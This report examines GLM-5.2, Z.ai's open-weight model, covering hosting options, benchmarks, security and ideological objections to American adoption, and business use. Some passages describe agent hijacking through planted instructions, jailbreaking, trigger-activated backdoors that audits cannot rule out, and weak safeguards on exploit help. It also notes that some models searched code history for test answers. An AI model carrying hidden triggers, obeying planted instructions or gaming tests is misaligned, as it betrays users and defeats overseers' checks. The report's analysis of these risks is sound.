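# Security and ideological objections to adopting GLM-5.2

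## What GLM-5.2 is and the three ways to run it

GLM-5.2 is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code. The Beijing company Z.ai released it in June 2026 for anyone to download. American companies soon began building products on it, and an argument followed in the United States over whether they should. Much of that argument depends on whose computers the model runs on.

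Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. The company grew out of the university's Knowledge Engineering Group, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai has released GLM models since March 2021. On 8 January 2026, Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. CAISI reports that the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in mid-July 2026, up from $7 billion at the listing.

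Subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan got GLM-5.2 on Saturday 13 June. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output. Anyone with a copy can run the model without asking its maker. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. Open-source AI is a stricter standard that also requires training code and enough information about the data to study and rebuild the model. Z.ai calls GLM-5.2 "open-source" on its repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, but the model doesn't meet that standard. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists its training data and the methods specific to it as undisclosed.

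### Size, price and licence

Sources give the model's size as either 744 billion or 753 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but both figures describe the same file. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, 744 billion is the headline figure Z.ai has used since GLM-5, an earlier model of the same design, and 753 billion is a count of everything in the published download. The download is 1.51 terabytes, or two bytes per parameter.

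The model uses only about 40 billion of these parameters to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a routing component selects eight of them, and one further block always runs. This "mixture of experts" design reduces the computation per token to that of a much smaller model. It does not reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts, so the whole set has to stay loaded.

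The model takes only text, up to a million tokens at once. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts this at about 1,500 A4 pages. The limit is five times that of its predecessor, GLM-5.1. A programmer can put a large part of a company's code into a single request, which is convenient but can also give all that code to whoever runs the model.

Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Willison compares this with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and $5 and $25 for recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The saving per task depends on how many tokens a model generates, and GLM-5.2 generates a lot. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that it used 43,000 output tokens per test task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1, and that a task cost about 46 cents. That was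 more than for four other open-weight models tested, but less than for any other model that scored as well.

Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which has long been common for ordinary software. Anyone may use, change, redistribute or sell the model, provided they pass on the copyright notice and the licence text. Z.ai advertised the release as having "no regional limits". The licence disclaims all warranty, so a company that builds on GLM-5.2 has no claim on Z.ai if the model causes damage. Z.ai has no practical way to take back copies that others have already downloaded.

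### One request, three routes

Suppose a programmer at an American insurance company asks a coding agent, a program that lets a model read files and run commands, why refunds come out a cent short. The agent sends the model the question, then the source file with the refund code, then perhaps a settings file and some test output. Where this data goes depends on how the company accesses GLM-5.2.

With the developer's API, the agent sends data over the internet to servers that Z.ai runs. That data includes the question, the code and whatever else the agent picked up, including any passwords in the settings file. Z.ai's coding plans, which cost between $12.60 and $112 a month, work the same way.

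A third-party host is a company that has downloaded the weights and sells access to its own running copy. The insurer's code goes to the host, and Z.ai receives none of it unless the host passes it on. Artificial Analysis named eight such hosts the day after the weights came out, including Fireworks, Baseten, DeepInfra and Nebius. NVIDIA added a trial service in July under its own terms of use. Switching is easy. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* how he connected Fireworks' copy to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main problem was that the agent sometimes sent images, which GLM-5.2 cannot accept.

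Not all of the eight third-party hosts are American. Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam, and SiliconFlow is a Chinese company. Willison used the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards each request to one of several providers (nine for GLM-5.2, nearly all at Z.ai's price). Code sent this way passes through two companies, and OpenRouter chooses the provider unless the customer specifies one.

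Self-hosting keeps the request on servers that the insurer owns or rents, and no AI company receives it. If the insurer rents the servers, it still has to trust the cloud provider that runs them.

The hardware puts most people off. Z.ai also publishes a compressed version of the weights, called FP8, which uses one byte per parameter instead of two but still comes to some 750 gigabytes. Dell's page for *GLM-5.2-FP8* lists three compatible configurations, all data-centre servers with eight high-end processors from NVIDIA or AMD. Eight NVIDIA H200 chips have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, which is enough to hold and run the FP8 version but not the full-precision one. A server with eight of these chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Stronger compression reduces the memory needed. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for GLM-5.3, a successor built on the same base model,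 at 217 gigabytes, which is still far beyond an ordinary office computer. That is little more than two bits per parameter, and compression that strong usually reduces accuracy.

Renting, by comparison, costs 46 cents per task. Fifty programmers who each ran twenty such tasks a day would spend about $460 a day, or roughly $115,000 in a working year. That would not buy the server, let alone pay the people to maintain it. Self-hosting makes sense for very heavy users and for those whose data must stay on site, while most others rent.

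### How capable it is

CAISI was one of the groups that ran the model themselves. It finished its assessment on 8 July 2026 and released it on 17 July (CAISI summary page, 2026). The assessment covers the model's ability in mathematics, science and software, its hacking skill, its resistance to agent hijacking (in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads) and its safeguards against misuse. The assessment does not cover hidden backdoors or political censorship, two of the main concerns of the model's critics.

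CAISI downloaded the weights and ran its tests on its own cloud servers, using the FP8 version, which is apparently the one Z.ai serves. It sent nothing to Z.ai's API or any third-party host, and it warns that results there may differ, especially on security and safeguards. It first checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. In the capability tests, it ran the American models with their outer filters off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

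CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. The comparison rests on a method from the design of school examinations, item response theory. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each test question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then scaled ability so that 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Because each model gets a single number, one that excels at exams but struggles with long programming jobs can score the same as one with the opposite profile.

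This matters because Z.ai made a bolder claim. It placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's leading models of the spring, at similar token use. CAISI's scores (in per cent) support that on some tests and contradict it on others:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rebuilding software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
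| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported faults in real projects | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience: olympiad-level science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 keeps up with Opus 4.8 on the science questions and the mathematics. On PortBench it is 19 points behind and, according to CAISI, significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. One possible reason for the gap is that PortBench is CAISI's own test and is not public, so its tasks cannot have ended up in anyone's training data. Another is that the mathematics tests have become too easy to separate good models, while porting a whole program is still hard enough to do so. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2 on PortBench,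 within the margin of error.

PortBench covers one kind of work, and other evaluators rated GLM-5.2 more favorably. Artificial Analysis gave it 51 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, compared with 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5. On the firm's test of office work, it matched GPT-5.5. Still, Z.ai's claim looks too high as a general description. Lambert, who admires the model, thought it was the first open-weight model to feel right as a general coding agent, and judged it comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out 204 days earlier. That gap is close to the lag of about six months that CAISI estimated.

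### The order on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, the day before subscribers got GLM-5.2, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but objected that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

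About three weeks later, the Commerce Department withdrew the order and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, the German broadcaster DW reported. Z.ai can hardly have built or scheduled its model in response to the order, since the letter reached Anthropic when it was already dawn on 13 June in Beijing. But the timing affected how people received GLM-5.2, because for its first weeks customers could download and keep a strong Chinese model while the best American one was unavailable.

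### Where it stands in December 2026

GLM-5.2 held the open-weight lead for about a month. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model nearly four times the size, which scored 57 on the Intelligence Index according to the Chinese technology writer 老编聊科技 (2026), in *Kimi K3实测*. Moonshot published the weights on 28 July. Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 followed in August and drew level with Kimi K3, both by then at 60. (The index changes its tests from time to time, so scores from different months do not compare exactly.)

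Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by 3 December the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. The best American one was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, on 1 December. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, Z.ai reports a score of 46.2 per cent for GLM-5.2, while Amazon (2026) measured 69.5 per cent for GLM-5.3, 74.2 for Ergo and 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

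Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, but the newer GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which is less open in one respect. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that organisations with a yearly turnover above $10 billion must pass a security review before they may offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. A large American cloud company can still host GLM-5.2 without that review.

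## The case against building on GLM-5.2

In July 2026 Blaze Media, a conservative American media company, published an article against building on models like GLM-5.2, arguing that they are "open" only in a limited sense and put those who build on them at risk. Senators, officials and commentators made related arguments the same summer, though most were discussing other models. Raleigh (2026), in the Washington Examiner op-ed *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, warned of global dependency, censorship and leverage over the West. The op-ed opens with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had just come first in six of seven categories in a ranking by the benchmarking firm Arena.ai. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, in *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), a letter of 29 July to the Commerce Secretary, named Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek but not GLM.

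The arguments still apply to GLM-5.2, because they rest mostly on where a model comes from and what its maker withholds. Z.ai resembles its Chinese competitors in both respects.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the objectors' best points form a chain:

1. A company in China cannot refuse the Chinese state.
2. A builder who downloads a model cannot find out everything that its training put there.
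3. Inside a product, a model reads files, writes code and answers customers, so a fault in the model becomes a fault in all of these.
4. Wide use makes the Chinese developers stronger, even where nobody pays them.
5. Use turns into dependence, and leaving later costs far more than staying away now.
6. Choosing a Chinese model is therefore a matter of national security, and a lower bill does not justify it.

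The bluntest statement about state control came from John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, who opened an investigation of Airbnb and of Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. They wrote that American adopters are "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*). A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, which gives Beijing strong leverage over Z.ai. But the law only establishes what Beijing could demand and is not evidence about GLM-5.2's architecture, much of which, such as the mixture of experts, is there to save computing power.

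The claim that a builder cannot rule out hidden behaviour is better supported. Cotton warns that Chinese developers may have put backdoors into their models, meaning behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input, and that "auditing produces limited assurances". An auditor can read the source code of ordinary software and follow what it does, but no one can read a rule such as "weaken the encryption if this customer's name appears" from GLM-5.2's roughly 744 billion weights. An auditor can test the model with different inputs, but a million harmless answers do not rule out a trigger that nobody tried.

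Cotton also gives an example of how a fault in a model could spread. Defence contractors use Cursor to write software for the Department of War, and Cursor's own coding model, Composer 2, is based on one of Moonshot's. The contractors and the department can therefore both depend on Moonshot's work without having chosen it. Cursor acknowledged Composer 2's origin in March 2026, according to a New York Post article reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Cheap Chinese AI models are quickly gaining customers across the US market* (2026). A company that builds on GLM-5.2 puts its own customers in the same position unless it tells them.

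Using GLM-5.2 can still help Z.ai even when an American company runs the weights on its own servers and pays Z.ai nothing. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, argues that permissive licences, low prices and collaboration speed up both the worldwide uptake of Chinese AI and the rate at which Chinese labs improve their models. Outside engineers find faults, write tools and publish improvements, all of which the developer can use. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026), a commentary that defends the Chinese labs, also says that releasing weights let these firms draw on AI researchers around the world, though it denies that Beijing had a grand strategy and explains open release as an adaptation to American chip controls.

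The law professor Chinmayi Sharma makes the most careful argument about dependence in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), which compares Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Chinese state credit helped spread that equipment across the developing world, and American officials feared it would be used to spy for Beijing. Sharma points out that no case of a Huawei backdoor used for state espionage has been publicly confirmed, and argues that Huawei's power came from being the supplier everyone had to return to. Removing the equipment has still been very expensive. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to take Chinese equipment out of rural American networks. Approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, Congress found another $3 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

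Sharma also says the comparison with Huawei fails because anyone can copy a weight file, unlike a Huawei switch, then run it on their own machines and keep it for good. Users depend instead on things around the file, such as cloud services, chips and trained staff, and above all on the next version, which only the developer can supply. If Z.ai never released another open model, an insurer that had fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on its own code would keep its model, but the model would fall behind, and the insurer would have to repeat the fine-tuning on an American replacement. Sharma considers this dependence shallow at present and expects it to deepen only if tools and training accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can switch away.

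Most of Sharma's examples are governments, among them Ethiopia and Malaysia, which buy whole systems with financing and training attached. An American company that rents GLM-5.2 from Fireworks or Baseten buys none of that, and it can change models in an afternoon if it has not fine-tuned anything. For most American users, dependence is therefore the weakest step in the argument.

The argument also mixes two kinds of harm. A hidden fault would hurt the builder and its customers. Stronger Chinese developers and national dependence would hurt the country, but one insurer's choice of coding model hardly affects either. An insurer that cares only about its own risk can therefore accept the argument about hidden faults and ignore the rest. Cotton seems to see this, since he asks the government to ban federal contractors from using Chinese models, partly to create demand for American ones.

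He cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American startups build on Chinese models, which may overstate the scale of the problem. In 2025 Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave a very similar number, but only for startups that already used open models, a much smaller group.

### How open the model is

Z.ai uses "open" as a selling point. Its founder, Tang Jie, announced GLM-5.2 with the words "The future of AI is open, and it is for the people." In *GLM 5.2 Is Out*, a discussion on Hacker News, a reader asked whether "open" meant only the weights or the data as well. Lambert, at Interconnects, thought Z.ai released the model on a Saturday to benefit from a perception that Anthropic was hostile to open science. He added that Chinese labs had taken every chance for an easy marketing win like this for a year or two.

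Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights but disclosed little about how it trained the model. According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026), the download came with a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. Z.ai also published a technical blog post and some of its training software, including slime, a framework for reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores). It did not release the training data, its method for filtering that data, or the full training method, so nobody outside Z.ai could rebuild the model or list what it learned from.

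The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set out the stricter standard for open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where the data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. The developer does not have to release data it has no right to share. GLM-5.2 meets the requirement on weights but not those on code and data information.

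A few developers publish more than the definition requires. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes its Olmo models with the training data, the code and intermediate versions saved during training. The leading American models, such as Claude and GPT, are among the least open.

| | Closed American models | GLM-5.2 | Open Source Initiative's definition | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
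| Weights | No | Yes, under the MIT licence | Required | Yes |
| Training code | No | In part | Required in full | Yes |
| Training data | No | No | Detailed description required | Yes, the data itself |
| How the developer filtered the data | No | No | Required | Yes |

Blaze Media was right that GLM-5.2 is open only in a limited sense. The usual reply is that this is true of most open-weight models, whoever makes them. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 without their training data, and Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama also come without theirs. Meta's licence restricts commercial use, as Sharma notes, while GLM-5.2's MIT licence does not. Dubach (2026) explains in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that open weights are narrower than open source, a distinction that applies to American models as much as Chinese ones.

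A second reply is that even limited openness helps an inspector. According to a Stanford study cited in *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* (AFP, in The Star, 2025), "the very nature of open-model releases enables better scrutiny". That is clearly right if the alternative is a closed model. A company with the weights of GLM-5.2 can run as many tests as it likes without asking anyone, examine the model's internal activity, and be sure that it is still using the version it tested. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic cannot examine the weights and has to take the company's word for the rest.

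These replies address the charge of false advertising but not the more important objection, which is that the training data is missing. If somebody suspected that Z.ai had deliberately taught GLM-5.2 a weak way of checking passwords, an investigator could only test the finished model. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data, so an investigator with the same suspicion about Olmo could also search that data for examples. Full data would help an auditor, but it would not settle everything, because a few planted documents are hard to find among trillions of words, and only retraining the model would prove that the published data was the data actually used.

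Customers of closed American models don't know what went into them either, but they have a contract with a company that American courts and regulators can reach. A user of GLM-5.2 has no comparable claim on Z.ai. A third-party host may offer a contract for its service, but it did not train the model and knows no more about the data than its customers do. The objection about openness thus becomes one about trust in the developer. Someone who trusts Z.ai at least as much as OpenAI has little reason to prefer gpt-oss on this ground, but someone who distrusts Z.ai has good reason to want training data that they can't get.

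### The ideological objections

Other objections concern the values in the model or the system that a purchase supports, and they would stand even if GLM-5.2 had no hidden faults.

A State Department spokesperson told CNBC in July 2026 that Chinese developers build their models to spread Beijing's account of events, suppress dissent and "reflect CCP ideology and values". Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* quotes the statement, which covers Chinese models as a group. The claim has some basis in Chinese law. Since 2023, rules have required AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer that wants to sell in China has to train or filter its models to comply.

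The statement does not distinguish between what a model's makers intended and what the model does, and only the second matters much to a builder. A slanted answer about Taiwan is a serious fault in a history tutor, but the same slant may never appear in a program that looks for a missing cent in insurance refunds. The objection would also apply to such programs if political training changed the code the model writes, but one informal test, reported in *Good news! GLM 5.2 does NOT apply Chinese political censorship onto codes* (Wong, 2026), found no sign of that. *GT investigates* (Gao and Huang, 2026) dismisses the talk of security and ideology as an attempt to spread fear, uncertainty and doubt. It was published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so it is no more independent a source than the State Department.

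Senator Rick Scott of Florida objects to American companies doing business with Chinese AI firms, an objection that would apply even if the model were safe and neutral. In June 2026 Axios reported that Microsoft was considering a version of DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork, a tool that lets office workers hand long projects to an AI model. Scott responded on 16 June, the day Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, that "American companies have no business selling out our national security" through such partnerships. Scott believes that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life and that companies working with firms under its control help it do so.

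How well this objection fits GLM-5.2 depends on how a company uses the model. A subscriber to Z.ai's coding plan pays Z.ai every month, and anyone who accepts Scott's premise should object to that. A company that downloads the weights, or rents them from an American host, pays Z.ai nothing and signs nothing with it, so "partnering" does not describe the relationship well. Such a company still provides the indirect help that the commission describes, through outside improvements and a growing reputation. But any one user's share of that help must be tiny, so the objection works better as an argument for a national policy than as a criticism of a particular firm.

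Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, made a broader argument about Kimi K3. He argued that if open-weight models dominate, the state will end up providing AI. That argument applies to open-weight models from any country, including GLM-5.2. Cotton, by contrast, wants more open models as long as they are American.

There is a simple economic argument for such a prediction. Training a leading model is expensive, and running a copy costs far less. If anyone may copy the weights, competition between hosts pushes the price close to the cost of running the model, so the developer has to recover its training costs elsewhere. If it can't, private investors eventually stop paying, and only governments have both the money and a reason to continue.

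GLM-5.2 fits this reasoning better than Kimi K3 does. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, so Moonshot can charge them, whereas Z.ai gave up that option with the MIT licence. But the prediction has not yet come true. According to Sharma, Moonshot's revenue from paid access reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3, which suggests that free weights can work as advertising for a paid service. Z.ai has raised billions by selling shares. *Beyond DeepSeek*, Stanford HAI's study of the Chinese developers, finds several business strategies built on open weights and considers their long-term viability uncertain.

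Some American commentators suspect that this is deliberate and compare the cheap models to dumping, the practice of selling goods abroad below cost to ruin competitors. Fortune's reply about chip controls answers that suspicion, but Ball's argument doesn't depend on intent, because free models push prices down whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it.

State provision also might not be so bad. Governments already pay for satellite navigation and weather data, and private companies build on both. But a government that pays for an AI model can influence how the model answers questions about that government. Ball's worry then overlaps with the State Department's, and the shared concern applies to every government that might pay for a model.

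### Charges against GLM-5.2 in particular

Fewer objections are specific to GLM-5.2 or its maker, Z.ai. The most damaging, if true, is about how Z.ai trained the model. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry, a company that makes software for security investigations, thought GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese firms of distilling their models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

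Graphistry put this forward as a suspicion. A model can resemble another because it trained on that model's answers, or because both trained on similar material, and the internet now contains a lot of text written by Claude and GPT. Z.ai could clear up much of the doubt by publishing its training data, but it has kept that data secret. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Brookings Institution researcher Chan (2026) calls distillation a real problem but argues that it can't alone explain how close Kimi K3 came to the best American models, and also credits Chinese talent and resources.

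The distillation charge is also in some tension with the one about Communist Party values, because the more GLM-5.2 was trained on the outputs of Claude and GPT, the more its judgements probably resemble theirs. Both charges can still be true, because a developer can distil an American model's programming skill and then train the result to avoid certain political subjects.

Axios also objects that users can remove the safety controls from a model they have downloaded, which is true of every open-weight model. CAISI found that the safeguards in GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it allow the model to help develop software exploits. They also block fewer sensitive questions about biology than those of the American models in the comparison. Garbarino told CNBC that it was "highly alarming" to read of a Chinese open-weight model matching American ones at some security tasks, a description that fits what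 Axios had reported about GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier. However, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 may resist agent hijacking and jailbreaking (when a user talks a model out of its safeguards) better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, so a bad result for DeepSeek on these points is weak evidence about GLM-5.2.

Businesses seem to worry most about their data. Chen and Soni, reporting for Reuters, describe data security as a major hurdle to large-scale adoption of GLM-5.2 and say it has already limited American companies' use of Chinese models. This is a strong objection to using Z.ai's own API, but a much weaker one to running the model on the customer's servers.

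Sharma describes Z.ai as state-backed and notes that it offers "sovereign AI agents" to governments in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The Beijing Municipal Government promotes GLM-5.2 on its English-language website as a local achievement. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu, as Z.ai was then called, to its Entity List of foreign parties to which exports need a licence, saying that the company's research helped to modernise China's military. The listing restricts what Americans may sell to Z.ai but does not forbid them to use its models.

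Congress has paid Z.ai less attention. Scott's Blocking CCP Spy Tech Act of May 2026 would require security officials to determine whether certain Chinese companies threaten the United States. According to NewsRadio 92.3's *Scott Introduces Bill Aimed At Chinese Tech Companies* (2026), it covers the "Six Little Dragons", a group that includes DeepSeek, two robot makers and the video game studio Game Science. Z.ai is not in the group, probably because the nickname refers to firms from Hangzhou and Z.ai is from Beijing.

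## The case for building on GLM-5.2

Critics and users largely agree on why companies adopt Chinese models. When two House committees wrote to the food delivery company DoorDash in July 2026, they acknowledged that such models can offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). In their final report, published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) added that the United States had no open-weight model that matched them on price and performance. Users of GLM-5.2 make the same points, and add that nobody can take a downloaded model away from them and that a ban would leave American firms paying more than their foreign rivals.

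### Who uses it and for what

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote in late June that the company had cut its AI spending nearly in half while its engineers used more tokens than ever. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, credits the saving to a move towards Kimi and GLM models. But Armstrong said only that Coinbase was "experimenting with defaulting to" GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.7, and this was the first of five measures (Econdash, *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*).

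Coinbase also sent each request to the cheapest model that could handle it, kept requests short, showed engineers what they were spending and improved caching, which lowers the price of reusing text a model has already processed. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reports that the cache hit rate rose from 5 to 60 per cent. The Chinese financial journalist 高 notes in *美国科技企业悄然转向中国AI模型，Coinbase带头用上GLM与Kimi* that Armstrong gave no absolute figures and that engineers could still choose a leading model for complex planning. So GLM-5.2 contributed to the saving, but outsiders can't tell how much.

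Databricks, an American data and AI company, published more useful evidence. It tested models on real changes to its own code, which runs to millions of lines in more than ten languages, and counted a task as solved only if the resulting code passed its tests. Some models searched the code's history for the answer, so Databricks blocked access to it. The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* reports that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 were both in the top group, which solved 82 to 90 per cent of the tasks, and that GLM-5.2 cost an average of $1.28 per task, compared with $1.94 for Opus 4.8.

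That seems to conflict with GLM-5.2's weak result on CAISI's PortBench. But PortBench consists of large porting jobs, while Databricks found that only 12 per cent of its engineers' coding tasks were highly complex. GLM-5.2 may be good enough for ordinary work and weaker on the hardest jobs. Databricks also has a commercial interest in the model, which it offers on its cloud platform. The Stack quotes a Databricks engineer on the "astonishing" demand for it there.

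Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, used GLM-5.2 for routine work on his calendar, documents and email. *Meet the American techies* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he moved many daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its launch and now recommends that anyone with serious AI workloads at least evaluate it. His switch is some evidence against the fear of dependence, although a person can change assistants more easily than a company can replace a model inside its products.

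Usage data show fast growth, though they don't all measure the same thing. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to AI models. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's daily tokens grew about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of the month. Growth always looks large when measured from a launch day, so GLM-5.2's rank is more informative. It was eleventh among all models in the last week of June.

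Open-weight developers' share of spending on the gateway rose in July from under 4 per cent to 8.6 per cent. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) attributes more than 90 per cent of that growth to Moonshot and Z.ai. Earlier open-weight models had mostly been used for cheap, high-volume work. Anthropic still received 65 per cent of spending overall and more than 80 per cent in coding agents. Open-weight models had a much larger share of the gateway's tokens, reaching a record 62 per cent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

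OpenRouter, the marketplace that Willison used, also ranks models by the tokens they process. At one point in mid-July, its top five models all came from Chinese companies, and in one week that month Chinese models processed 57 per cent of the tokens that American firms sent through it. These figures cover only one marketplace, which is popular with developers, and leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or run models themselves. Counting tokens also favours wordy models like GLM-5.2, which can rank higher without doing more work.

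Ramp, which tracks what its customers spend on AI, found that 6.1 per cent of the businesses buying AI in July paid for a platform that serves open-weight models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this growth had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks and other regulated firms have been especially reluctant. In *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, the technology analyst Poe Zhao expects "partial routing, not overnight replacement", which matches what Coinbase and Databricks describe.

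### What a task costs

GLM-5.2's list price per output token is less than a fifth of Opus 4.8's, yet Databricks saved only a third. The difference comes mostly from how many tokens each model uses. A coding agent resends much of its context at every step, so taking more steps raises the cost of input as well as output.

Suppose Opus 4.8 reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 to fix the insurer's refund program. At list prices, without caching, the bill depends on how much more GLM-5.2 reads and writes to get the same result:

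| Model and token use | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| GLM-5.2, same number of tokens | $0.28 | $0.09 | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.2, twice as many | $0.56 | $0.18 | $0.74 |
| GLM-5.2, three times as many | $0.84 | $0.26 | $1.10 |

GLM-5.2 loses its cost advantage if it uses about four times as many tokens as the model it replaces. The one-third saving at Databricks corresponds to about 2.7 times as many. Caching discounts and different settings would change these figures, but higher token use explains how a model can cost a fifth as much per token and two thirds as much per task.

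Buyers can pay less than Z.ai's list price because several hosts compete to sell access to the same weights. By the autumn, Vercel's page for the model advertised discounted rates from $0.56 per million input tokens and $1.80 per million output tokens. At those rates, the refund task would cost about 40 cents even with 2.7 times the tokens.

A company can also save money by keeping its model and changing the coding agent. In one Databricks comparison, Opus 4.8 cost less than half as much per task in Pi as in Claude Code, which sends the model far more material, and the pass rate barely changed. A company that only wants a lower bill could try that first and avoid the argument about China.

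How much cheaper Chinese and open-weight models look also depends on the comparison. According to OpenRouter's figures, Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than Western ones. The investor Tunguz weighted input and output prices nine to one and found that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model.

### Control over the model

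Users can keep an open-weight model, which is a stronger reason to build on one than price, an advantage any cheap model has. In June, the US government's order on Claude Fable 5 cut off paying customers overnight, and Z.ai used the occasion to argue that advanced AI should not be subject to "withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that developers increasingly saw a significant risk in relying only on American companies' APIs.

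The argument is fully true only for those who have a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them. Anyone who uses GLM-5.2 through a host such as Fireworks depends on that host, and the US government could order American hosts to stop serving the model, as some in Congress would like. Even so, a host's customer is better off than a customer of a closed model, because if one host raises its prices or shuts down, another can offer the same weights.

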